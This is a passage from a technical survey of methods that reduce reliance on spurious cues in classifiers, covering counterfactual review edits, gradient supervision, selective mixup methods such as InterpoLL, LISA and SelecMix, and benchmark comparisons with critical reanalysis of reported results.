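Averaging over a group cancels differences unrelated to the cue, but this is unnecessary when two samples differ in only one respect. A *counterfactual pair* is two nearly identical samples with different labels, such as a film review and the same review edited to reverse its verdict. Whatever changed between them must matter for the label, so the pair helps identify a core feature without anyone having to name the spurious cue. Pairs inferred from a first model rarely isolate a single difference.

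### Edited film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, collected such pairs for 2,440 film reviews. They paid crowd workers to rewrite each review to reverse its verdict without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. A revision took about five minutes.

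In the original reviews, "romantic" tends to appear in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so in the combined data they appear equally often in positive and negative reviews and no longer predict the label. A linear classifier trained on the original reviews scored 80.0% on original reviews but 51.0%, chance level, on edited ones. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

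Kaushik and colleagues then trained BERT on 3,400 reviews, half of them edited, and compared it with BERT trained on 3,400 originals. The model trained on the mixed data was more accurate on Amazon reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), tweets (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%). It was 1.7 points less accurate on original film reviews.

This is still ordinary training, with no term that compares a review with its edited version.

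### Gradient supervision

Teney and colleagues keep the two samples together and use the difference between them as a training signal. For a model with one output, where a high value means "positive", the method works as follows:

1. Represent the negative sample as a vector $x_i$ and the positive one as $x_j$. These are word vectors or features from a pretrained image network, not raw pixels.
2. Take the vector from one to the other, $\hat g = x_j - x_i$.
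3. Compute $g=\nabla_x f(x_i)$, the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. It points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest.
4. Penalise the angle between the two vectors:

$$L_{\text{GS}} = 1-\frac{g\cdot\hat g}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\hat g\rVert}$$

5. Add this penalty, multiplied by λ, to the ordinary loss. Each batch then needs two extra backward passes through the network.

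The penalty is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The published formula uses $x_j-x_i$ whichever sample is positive, but that difference has to run from the negative sample to the positive one, because the gradient points towards higher output.

The justification is a first-order approximation. If the samples are close together, $f(x_j)\approx f(x_i)+g\cdot(x_j-x_i)$, where $g$ is the gradient of $f$ at $x_i$. The two outputs should differ because the labels do, and for a gradient of a given length, they differ most when the gradient lines up with the edit, $x_j-x_i$.

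Suppose a review has two features: its opinion (+1 for praise, −1 for complaint) and its genre (+1 for romance, −1 for horror). A complaint about a horror film is (−1, −1), and the edited version is (1, −1), so the difference is (2, 0). For a linear model with output $w_1\cdot\text{opinion}+w_2\cdot\text{genre}$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$ everywhere, and the penalty is

$$1-\frac{w_1}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}$$

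With a weight of 1 on opinion and 0.9 on genre, the model scores the complaint −1.9 and the edited review 0.1. Both scores have the correct sign, even though the model relies on genre almost as much as on opinion. The penalty is 0.26. It falls to 0.11 when the genre weight is 0.5 and reaches zero only when the genre weight is zero and the opinion weight is positive. Teney and colleagues' sentiment model, a linear classifier on averaged word vectors, is nearly this simple.

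### How much it adds to the edited samples

Teney and colleagues used the edited film reviews and a similar set of edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. For COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, they took images in which other researchers had used an image generator to paint over an object, and removed that object from the labels. For VQA-CP, which tests question answering about images, they made their own pairs by masking the regions that people look at to find the answer.

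The table gives their results on out-of-distribution tests. The COCO figures are mean average precision on edited images whose combinations of objects never appear in training, and the other figures are percentage accuracy. The last column gives results for gradient supervision on randomly paired samples.

| Test | Original samples | With edited samples | With gradient supervision | Random pairs |
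|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, unseen combinations | 54.8 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| VQA-CP | 42.4 | 46.0 | 46.8 | – |
| Amazon reviews | 78.6 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 47.4 |
| Tweets | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 82.8 | 87.4 | 88.8 | 57.4 |
| MultiNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |

Across the three review and tweet tests, adding the edited samples raises accuracy by 3.0 points on average, and gradient supervision adds another 1.5. On MultiNLI, the edited samples lower accuracy, and gradient supervision raises it to just above its original level. Using random pairs also recovers most of that loss, so the gain may have little to do with the edits. A weaker VQA model, tested only on questions that are neither yes/no nor about numbers, does slightly worse with gradient supervision (44.7% versus 45.0% without it).

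The language models in these experiments were small. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, repeated the comparison on the same edited text with four pretrained models. Relative to simply mixing in the edited samples, gradient supervision changed average out-of-distribution accuracy as follows, in percentage points:

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | Sentence-BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
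| Inference | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

The eight changes average almost exactly zero, so the benefit that Teney and colleagues found does not seem to carry over reliably to pretrained language models.

### Keeping the label and changing the cue

The reverse relation keeps the label and changes only the cue, as when the same duck is shown on a lake and in a forest. In the film example, a favourable review of a romance, (1, 1), would pair with an equally favourable review of a horror film, (1, −1). A linear model's outputs for the two differ by $2w_2$, so penalising the difference again reduces the weight on genre. But someone has to know the cue to change it, and the penalty by itself does not make the model use the opinion.

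Image generators have made these pairs much easier to produce. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, find the object in each training image, cut it out with a segmentation model and use a diffusion model to generate four new backgrounds. For Waterbirds, these are an ocean, a misty lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. They then paste the original bird back in and discard any image in which an object detector no longer detects the bird.

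Training has two stages. The first uses no class labels. For ten passes through the data, a contrastive loss pulls together the representations of two variants of the same image and pushes apart those of variants of different images, called negatives. About a quarter of the negatives share the anchor image's background prompt, which further discourages the model from relying on the background. The second stage trains a classifier for six passes, the first two with all groups weighted equally and the rest with Group DRO, so the method does need group labels.

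The figures below are worst-group accuracy in per cent. The MetaShift test images show cats and dogs on shelves, and the NICO++ test images show foxes and wolves in autumn scenes and dim light. None of these settings appears in training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Best rival | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| MetaShift | 61.3 | 67.1 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
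| NICO++ | 74.9 | 76.1 | 87.3 | 87.4 |

Only the lead on MetaShift is more than 0.1 points, and the standard deviation there is about 2 points. The test of each component on Waterbirds is more informative. Without the contrastive stage, Group DRO with the generated images gave 89.6%, less than the 91.6% it gave on the original images. The extra images were therefore of little use until the training compared them with one another. Using one learning rate for all layers, instead of lower rates for the early ones, did more harm, reducing the result to 85.8%.

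The published data counts are also inconsistent. Half the prompts specify a land background, so the number of waterbirds on land should rise from 56 to about 2,200, but the paper lists 280. It seems to count each variant under its source image's background rather than its new one. If the training did the same, many images were assigned to the wrong group for Group DRO.

Cue-swapped pairs can also supply a relation that the training data lack. In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) used a version of Waterbirds in which every bird stands on its usual background, so no method could infer an informative pair from the data. They made 124 pairs by swapping the background behind a bird. Each training iteration first takes a corrective step that reduces the difference within these pairs, then an ordinary step on the classification loss. The method multiplies the features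 by the final layer's weights before comparing them, so the difference includes only what the classifier uses. If the model predicts different classes for too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary step to a fraction of the corrective one.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 37.9% to 86.3%, and even 40 pairs gave 83.9%. The best competing method reached 56.7%, but its training data had no images of waterbirds on land, while every waterbird pair contains one. A fairer comparison would be with ordinary training that includes the swapped images.

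Results were weaker on CelebA, where an image editor changed the gender of 1,208 faces, with instructions to keep the hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7%, well short of Group DRO's 88.9%, and average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. Surner and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the pairs, because changing a face's gender tends to change the hairstyle too, and an edited photograph differs from a real one in ways unrelated to gender.

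The reverse relation also assumes that the label never depends on the cue. In the talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He (2022) separates cues that are irrelevant to the label from cues that are necessary but not sufficient. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is a spurious cue for contradiction in inference data, but a model needs it to understand "I don't love dogs". Making a representation invariant to "not" would remove information the task needs. *DivIL* (2025) describes a related problem, over-invariance, in which training for invariance on synthetic data also weakened some core features.

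### When edits cover only some core features

Counterfactual pairs mark features that matter, but they can still lead a model to ignore other useful features. There are usually several ways to reverse a label, and an editor needs only one. In He's example, the training data are "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). The edits add "not" to the first sentence and change "boring" to "fascinating" in the second. In a simple word-counting classifier, the weights of "book" and "movie" drop to zero, as intended, but so does the weight of "good", because it now appears once under each label.

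Gradient supervision has the same weakness. Suppose there are two core features and one cue, and every edit changes only the first core feature. Weights of (1, 1, 0), which use both core features and not the cue, get a penalty of 0.29, the same as weights of (1, 0, 1), which use the cue instead of the second core feature. The method therefore depends on varied edits. If half the edits change the first core feature and half the second, the average penalty is lowest at (1, 1, 0).

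Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed this for linear regression with normally distributed features. Let a be the share of the core signal (the squared length of its mean vector) that the edits cover. When the core signal and the cue are equally strong, they prove that editing does more harm than good if a is below about 0.77. Working through their stated assumptions gives a lower threshold. The error relative to the ideal model is 1/6 without edits and

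$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

with them, so the break-even point is one half. Either way, complete edits remove the error, while edits that cover a quarter of the signal nearly double it, from 0.17 to 0.30.

They then tested whether this happens with real edits. They sorted the edited SNLI sentences by type of edit and trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on 1,400 samples of one type at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy on three types of edit.

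| Training data | Insertions | Word replacements | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited samples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Word replacements | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 76.4 | 77.1 | 66.8 |

Compared with training on unedited data, training on insertions raises accuracy on insertions but lowers it by 7 points on word replacements and 14 on negation. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest type of edit, carries over best to other types. Adding more types of edit while keeping the number of samples fixed raised accuracy on MultiNLI.

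Existing edited data don't seem varied enough. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared 8,300 original and edited samples with 8,300 ordinary ones and found no advantage on MultiNLI. The edited set contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, against 60,200 in the ordinary set. Joshi and He found that edited data helped only with fewer than about 2,000 samples. The benefit also depended on the model. BERT gained 0.5 points, while RoBERTa, which had presumably learned more of the core features in pretraining, lost 3.8.

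Edits can strengthen a spurious cue. Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and workers used it often. Among samples with a negation word, the share of contradictions rose from 52% in the originals to 66% in the edited data. On tests where negation does not mean contradiction, models trained on edited data scored about 8 points lower than those trained on unedited samples.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) defend the edits in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* by proposing a test that adds noise to the edited words and then to the rest of the text. If noise in the edited words lowers accuracy both in and out of distribution, while noise elsewhere improves it out of distribution, the edits probably mark core features. The test only shows whether the edited words matter, so it does not answer the objection about core features that nobody edited.

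### Wider edits and more comparisons

One remedy is to make larger and more varied edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses a language model to rewrite reviews more freely, and reports better results on sentiment than with minimal edits. Qiu and colleagues trained T5 on one to four edited versions of each SNLI sample. Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 58.6% to 64.5%, while training on 20,000 unedited samples gave 61.2%. The training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 samples, so variety may explain only part of the rise.

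Another approach is to change the training objective. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls the neglect of unedited core features "myopia". Qiu and colleagues counter it with a contrastive loss, in which an anchor's positives are samples with the same label and its negatives include its own edited version. Unlike the edited version, which differs from the anchor in one feature, the other negatives differ in many, so the loss encourages the model to keep using the rest of the text.

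Their method scored 1.5 points higher on sentiment and 2.2 higher on inference than mixing in the edited samples, averaged over the four pretrained models. Much of this gain may come from the contrastive loss itself. RoBERTa trained with a contrastive loss on unedited samples and their paraphrases reached 89.3% on sentiment and 65.9% on inference, compared with 89.9% and 66.8% for the full method. On the negation test, where edits had done the most harm, the version without edits still scored higher, at 56.9% against 55.2%.

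## How does mixing samples weaken a cue?

Mixing makes a new training sample by averaging two existing ones, so unlike edited and generated pairs, it doesn't need anyone to produce a new text or image. In the earlier two-coordinate example, a waterbird on water is (1, 1) and a waterbird on land is (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), which has a bird but no background, and its label is still "waterbird". A linear model with weight $w_1$ on the bird and $w_2$ on the background outputs $w_1+w_2$ for the original waterbird on water, so raising either weight lowers the loss. For the averaged sample it outputs $w_1$, so only the weight on the bird can lower the loss.

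The two samples can also be mixed unevenly. If the bird on land contributes a share λ, the result is (1, 1 − 2λ), so the cue shrinks steadily to zero as λ rises to one half, then changes sign.

### Why random pairs do not do this

*Mixup*, a common way to enlarge a training set, takes a weighted average of randomly chosen samples and of their labels. Mixing 70% of a waterbird on water, (1, 1), with 30% of a landbird on land, (−1, −1), gives (0.4, 0.4) with the label "70% waterbird". The background changes in proportion to the label, so it predicts the new label as well as it predicted the old ones. In Waterbirds, about 90% of random pairs consist of two images with the usual background.

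Random mixing can even favour the cue. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, proved that a linear model trained with mixup on two classes learns almost only the feature that varies least within each class. If the background is always exactly 1 or −1, a 70:30 mix of the two classes always has a background value of 0.4, which matches the mixed label perfectly. If the bird's coordinate varies between 1 and 3 in size, the same mix can have any value from −0.2 to 1.8, so the bird predicts the mixed label less precisely, even though it separates the classes better.

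They tested this on photographs of aeroplanes and cars, setting one colour value of the top-left pixel according to the class in the training images only. Mixup had a high test error at every setting they tried, while ordinary training with a penalty on large weights did much better. The cue matched the class in every training image. It was also faint, which helps the weight penalty because a model needs a large weight to use a faint cue. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022), an earlier paper by Chidambaram, Ge and others, reported the opposite result. Random mixup had the lowest test error when the researchers added artificial spurious features. The strength of those features depended on the rest of the image, so they may not have been the features that varied least.

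Results on standard benchmarks are also mixed. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that random mixup lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 56.2% but raised it on CivilComments from 56.0% to 67.2%.

### InterpoLL

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, choose the pairs so that the cue shrinks and the label stays the same. Their method, InterpoLL, is for text, where a typical cue is word overlap: in MultiNLI, a sentence that shares many words with another usually follows from it. The method works as follows:

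1. Train a small language model, TinyBERT, in the ordinary way. Treat the training examples it gets wrong as minority examples and the rest as majority examples.
2. For each majority example $x_i$ in a batch, draw a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label, and a random number λ between 0 and 0.5.
3. Mix their representations:

$$z_i=(1-\lambda)\,h(x_i)+\lambda\,h(x_j)$$

4. Compute the ordinary classification loss from $z_i$ instead of $h(x_i)$, and update the whole network. Minority examples keep their own representations.

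Words cannot be averaged directly, so $h(x)$ is the vector that BERT's final layer computes for the marker that opens the text.

InterpoLL weakens the cue without removing it. Because λ averages 0.25, the cue value of a majority example in the two-coordinate picture falls from 1 to 0.5 on average, and it never changes sign. With 95% majority examples, the average product of cue and label falls from 0.90 to about 0.43, while the core feature keeps its full strength. Minority examples also gain influence, since they make up 5% of the data but about 29% of the mixed representations by weight.

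Korakakis and colleagues trained BERT on six English datasets. Three are for sentence-pair tasks: MultiNLI, FEVER (whether evidence supports a claim) and QQP (whether two questions mean the same). The others are FDCL18 (abusive tweets), CivilComments and Amazon reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Correct-N-Contrast | InterpoLL |
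|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | OOD test set | 62.4 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| FEVER | OOD test set | 55.9 | 64.1 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| QQP | OOD test set | 33.8 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 56.9 |
| FDCL18 | Minority groups | 35.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 61.2 |
| CivilComments | Minority groups | 63.5 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Amazon | Reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 55.2 |

On the first five datasets, InterpoLL beats the best of nine competing methods by 3.1 to 4.6 points, with standard deviations of about a point or less. It lowers in-distribution accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.3 points. On Amazon, where ordinary training beat all nine, it leads by 1.4 points. GLUE-X trains a model on one dataset, such as film reviews, and tests it on others for the same task, such as product reviews. InterpoLL raised average accuracy there from 69.3% to 72.4%, while the best competing method reached 69.9%.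 With eight larger models, of up to 3 billion parameters, the average gain over ordinary training on out-of-distribution tests was between 5.4 and 6.7 points.

### What the ablations show about InterpoLL

The choice of first model hardly affected accuracy on HANS, the out-of-distribution test for MultiNLI. Accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% whether the first model was tiny, large, briefly trained or heavily regularised. It was 75.3% with no separate first model, when the main model's own mistakes after two passes were used to identify the minority examples. The first models found between 92.7% and 97.1% of the true minority examples, but these figures don't show what share of the selected examples were minority examples.

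The direction of mixing matters. Adding majority features to minority examples, rather than the reverse, raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on HANS. Mixing examples from different classes also worked less well than mixing examples from the same class. Mixing helped at every layer of BERT, and most in the upper layers.

Korakakis and colleagues also tried three other distributions for λ, all centred on 0.5 and reaching up to 1, and accuracy dropped sharply. Cancellation alone does not easily explain this drop, since an average λ of 0.5 would bring the average cue value of majority examples to zero. They argue that too large a share of minority features stops the model from fitting the majority examples.

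The cleanest test used an artificial cue, a prefix added to each MultiNLI training example. The prefix gave the true label with probability p and a random label otherwise. In the test set it was always random. With three classes, a random label is right a third of the time, so the prefix was correct with probability p + (1 − p)/3 in training and 1/3 in testing.

| p | Prefix matches the label | Ordinary training | InterpoLL |
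|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 60.9% | 73.5% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 55.9% | 72.9% |

InterpoLL makes no difference when the cue is weak and gains 17 points when the cue is strong, which is what we would expect if it acts on the cue. But even at p = 0.8, 13% of the examples contradict the prefix, compared with 5% in Waterbirds.

InterpoLL seems to leave about as much of the shortcut features in the representation as ordinary training does, although Korakakis and colleagues report a reduction. They measured how easily a second model could extract these features. For word overlap, the score was 2.7 with InterpoLL and 2.9 with ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. For the subsequence cue, the scores were equal. Several older methods made the cues much easier to extract, with scores of up to 4.5 for overlap, and InterpoLL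 avoids this side effect. Most of the improvement probably comes from how the model uses the representation.

They also removed two known shortcuts from the MultiNLI training data, and InterpoLL still scored 71.9% on HANS, compared with 54.3% for ordinary training. But one step deleted every entailment with high word overlap, which makes high overlap a cue for non-entailment, so this test reverses the cue instead of removing it. In another test, they made 5% of the training labels wrong. Ordinary training fell from 84.9% with clean labels to 41.8% on MultiNLI, while InterpoLL scored 64.8%. That fall is implausibly large for so little noise, and on CivilComments, which has two classes, ordinary training scored 44.3%, worse than random guessing. Something other than the noise probably went wrong in those runs.

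InterpoLL is cheap. Training on MultiNLI took five hours, against four for ordinary training, eight for Just Train Twice and 39 for Correct-N-Contrast.

### LISA and the effect of resampling

An earlier method, LISA, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, also mixes chosen pairs instead of random ones. It needs a cue label (a "domain", in their terms) for every training sample and has two rules for choosing partners:

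- Same class, different cue. A waterbird on water and a waterbird on land give (1, 1 − 2λ), as before.
- Same cue, different class. A waterbird on water and a landbird on water, with the waterbird contributing a share λ, give (2λ − 1, 1). The label changes with λ while the background stays fixed, so the background is useless for predicting it.

The method picks one of the rules at random for each batch. Yao and colleagues used both rules equally often on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, but only the same-class rule on CivilComments, where the cues are eight identities. Images can be mixed pixel by pixel or by pasting a patch of one into the other.

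The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent from their paper.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Rare groups weighted up | The same, with random mixup | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 89.2 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 69.2 | 66.1 | 72.6 |

On Waterbirds, giving rare groups more weight accounts for 24 points of LISA's 25.5-point gain. For linear classifiers and groups with normally distributed features, Yao and colleagues prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training or random mixup when the cue is strong. The bound includes an error term that grows with the number of features divided by the size of the smallest groups. A ResNet-50 representation has 2,048 features and the smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, a ratio of about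 37, so the theorem does not guarantee a lower error on Waterbirds.

In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) explain why so much of the benefit comes from weighting. Choosing partners by rule changes how often each group appears in training, even before any mixing. The table applies LISA's rules to the Waterbirds counts, counting both members of each pair equally.

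| Group | Share of the data | Pairs with the same background, different class | Pairs with the same class, different background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 12.9% | 11.6% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 37.1% | 11.6% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

Under either rule, the share of waterbirds is the same on both backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the class. The same-background rule also balances the classes.

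To separate the effect of mixing from that of resampling, Teney and colleagues trained on the chosen pairs without mixing them. On Waterbirds, the best version of selective mixing did no better than drawing equally from all four groups, so they attribute its whole gain to resampling. On CivilComments, the best rule for choosing pairs worked better without mixing. Mixing helped on a set of yearbook portraits from different decades, where the task is to tell men from women. There, mixing same-class pairs beat ordinary training even though it leaves the class proportions unchanged, and combining it with balanced classes gave the best result.

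Resampling helps on these benchmarks because their test sets are more balanced than their training sets. When Teney and colleagues swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook data, making the test set less balanced than the training set, the methods that had helped became harmful.

The same question applies to InterpoLL, which raises the weight of minority examples about sixfold in the 95% example. Its published ablations do not include training on the same partners without mixing. The closest substitute is Just Train Twice, which repeats the misclassified examples and reached 71.8% on HANS, 3.8 points below InterpoLL. LISA reached 72.2% in the same comparison. On CivilComments, Korakakis and colleagues found that InterpoLL beat LISA by 3.2 points, but LISA's own paper reported 72.6% with a smaller model, which would cut the lead to 1.3 points.

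### SelecMix

*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) follows the same two rules as LISA, but without using cue labels. It assumes that a network learns the cue before the core feature, and trains an auxiliary network with a contrastive loss that gives extra weight to pairs the network already represents as similar. This keeps the auxiliary network focused on whatever it learned first. For each image, the method searches the batch for either the same-class partner that the auxiliary network represents as least similar, or the partner from another class that it represents as most similar.

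With true cue labels, every such pair would contain at least one minority example. This is more likely to be the partner, since most images in the batch are ordinary. SelecMix therefore gives the partner more than half the weight and gives the mix the partner's label. In the two-coordinate example, mixing a waterbird on water with a partner on land gives an average cue value of −0.5 with SelecMix, compared with 0.5 with InterpoLL. SelecMix thus creates new exceptions to the cue, while InterpoLL makes ordinary examples less typical.

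The table shows accuracy in per cent on test images for which the cue does not predict the label. This version of Colored MNIST has ten digits, each with a usual colour. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each kind of object usually has its own kind of image damage, such as blur.

| Minority share in training | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, SelecMix | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ordinary | Corrupted CIFAR-10, SelecMix |
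|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35.7 | 70.5 | 23.3 | 38.1 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 83.6 | 26.1 | 41.9 |
| 2% | 65.4 | 87.0 | 31.0 | 47.7 |
| 5% | 82.1 | 91.6 | 42.0 | 54.0 |

Giving the minority partner more weight seems to matter most when such partners are scarce. When Hwang and colleagues gave both methods the true cue labels, SelecMix beat LISA on Colored MNIST by 9.7 points at a 0.5% minority share and by 1.5 points at 5%. SelecMix repeats the scarce examples heavily, so resampling may also explain much of this advantage. Hwang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say the method implicitly gives those examples more weight. Same-label mixing has since spread to other fields. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2025) uses it to create interactions that are rare in the records of an adaptive exam.

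### Letting the network find the relations

In some methods, the network learns which samples to mix. *BatchFormer* (Hou, Yu and Tao, 2022) inserts an attention layer between the image network and the classifier. This layer replaces each image's representation with a weighted combination of the representations of all the images in the batch, using weights that the network learns. The loss on one image therefore also adjusts the representations of the others.

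After training, a model usually has to classify one image at a time, so it cannot use the attention layer that mixes samples. Hou and colleagues therefore train a single classifier on the representations from both before and after the layer, then remove the layer for testing. Without the shared classifier, accuracy on a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes fell from 50.9% to 42.4%.

BatchFormer was designed for scarce data in general, and nothing in it makes the network pair images that differ in the cue, so the network could just as well learn to combine images with the same background. The PACS benchmark tests a model on a style of picture absent from training, such as sketches. BatchFormer raised average accuracy on it from 79.1% to 79.8%. Adding BatchFormer to a stronger training method produced gains of 0.6 to 2.7 points on four such benchmarks. Heat maps show the network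 attending more to the object and less to the scenery, but only for a few example images. Hou and colleagues note that the improvement is limited for models with strong data augmentation and balanced data.

*LatentDR* (Liu, Khose and colleagues, 2023) retested BatchFormer on five benchmarks of this kind with a larger network. BatchFormer averaged 63.3% accuracy, against 62.9% for ordinary training, but was 1.4 points worse than ordinary training on PACS. The paper's own method uses one attention layer to degrade each representation by blending in information from the rest of the batch, and trains the classifier to predict the batch's average label from the degraded version. A second attention layer then uses the original batch to restore the representation, from which the classifier must predict the original label. Neither layer is used at test time.

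LatentDR averaged 65.7%, compared with 63.6% for random mixup. On tissue slides from a hospital not seen in training, a variant raised accuracy from 72.3% to 81.3%. It is less clear how much of this comes from relations between samples. On PACS, the full method gained 2.2 points over ordinary training, and a version that replaced the blending step with random noise gained 1.2, though its restoring step still used the batch.

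### When mixing fails

Mixing within a class needs minority examples as partners. In Waterbirds, the 1,057 waterbirds on water would have to share the 56 on land, so each partner would appear about 19 times per pass through the data, which again risks memorisation. SelecMix has a further difficulty because it looks for partners only in the current batch. At a 0.5% minority share, a batch of 256 images would contain about 1.3 minority examples spread over ten classes, so the "least similar" partner for most images would be another majority image.

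The partners are also hard to find once the first model has memorised them, which tends to happen within a few passes over the training data, according to *Diffusing DeBias* (2025). If there are no minority examples, mixing in the first model's mistakes would not weaken the cue.

Results for related methods suggest how much accuracy can drop when no training image contradicts the cue. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares the usual Waterbirds data with a version in which every bird has its usual background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.4% for ordinary training, and from 79.1% to 61.5% for LfF, which reweights samples using a deliberately biased model. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that existing methods trained on such fully biased data often do worse than random guessing on images that contradict the cue. Its method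 creates such images by editing existing ones, and these could also serve as partners for mixing.

Even with enough partners, averaging cancels a cue only if the rest of the network responds to it roughly linearly. Suppose a later layer's output depends only on whether the background coordinate is positive. In InterpoLL's mixes, that coordinate is 1 − 2λ, which is positive for every λ below 0.5, so the layer's output would not change. Mixing just before the final classifier avoids most of this problem because little processing remains, which may be why mixing in the upper layers worked best for BERT. Mixing pixels is riskier, since a lake blended with a forest can still be recognisable as a lake. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that linear mixing is often too simple when the training data come from very different sources.

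The same-class rule also relies on many samples sharing a label. Yao and colleagues say such samples are hard to find in object detection and generative modelling.

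## Do the out-of-distribution gains hold up?

Most of the reported gains come from the inventors of each method. Other researchers have rerun a few of the methods, usually as baselines for their own, with mixed results. Gradient supervision gained nothing on average when Qiu and colleagues applied it to pretrained language models. BatchFormer beat ordinary training by only 0.4 points in the LatentDR comparison. Correct-N-Contrast did much better, averaging 61.5% on the six text datasets that Korakakis and colleagues used to test InterpoLL, against 50.8% for ordinary training and 61.6% for Group DRO. Researchers have little reason to tune a competing method generously, so that gain of nearly 11 points over ordinary training is probably real.

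### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, X-rays and clinical notes. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 randomly chosen settings, picked the best on validation data and reran it with three random seeds. Two of the methods, LISA and an MMD penalty, compare or combine chosen samples. The MMD penalty is an older kind, designed to make representations similar across domains, and it lacks the weights that Makar and colleagues use to break the link between class and cue.

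In the strictest setting, where the methods had no cue labels for training or validation, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ordinary training and 60.0% for LISA. This is a weak test of LISA, because without cue labels, methods that need groups have to use classes instead, which makes LISA the same as random mixup. LISA and random mixup have identical scores on all 12 datasets.

The results with cue labels are more informative. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on five of the datasets. Resampling draws equally from all groups. MIMIC-CXR is a chest X-ray dataset, and NICO++ contains images of objects in varied settings.

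| Dataset | Ordinary training | Resampling | Random mixup | LISA | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 73.7 | 54.5 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9 | 71.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| NICO++ | 37.6 | 40.0 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 40.7 |
| Mean | 63.9 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 63.6 |

LISA's gain of about 5 points holds up, but resampling and Group DRO (68.9%) gain almost as much. This fits what Teney and colleagues found later the same year, that resampling explains much of the benefit of selective mixing. The MMD penalty brings no gain on average and loses 9 points on CivilComments, perhaps because it matches representations without regard to class.

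Yang and colleagues also trained the representation and the final layer separately. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing the data for the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing it for the representation lowered it by 0.3 points. Ordinary training had apparently already produced usable core features. This weakens the case for methods that mainly aim to change the representation, although balanced sampling is a much less targeted way to change it than a loss on chosen pairs.

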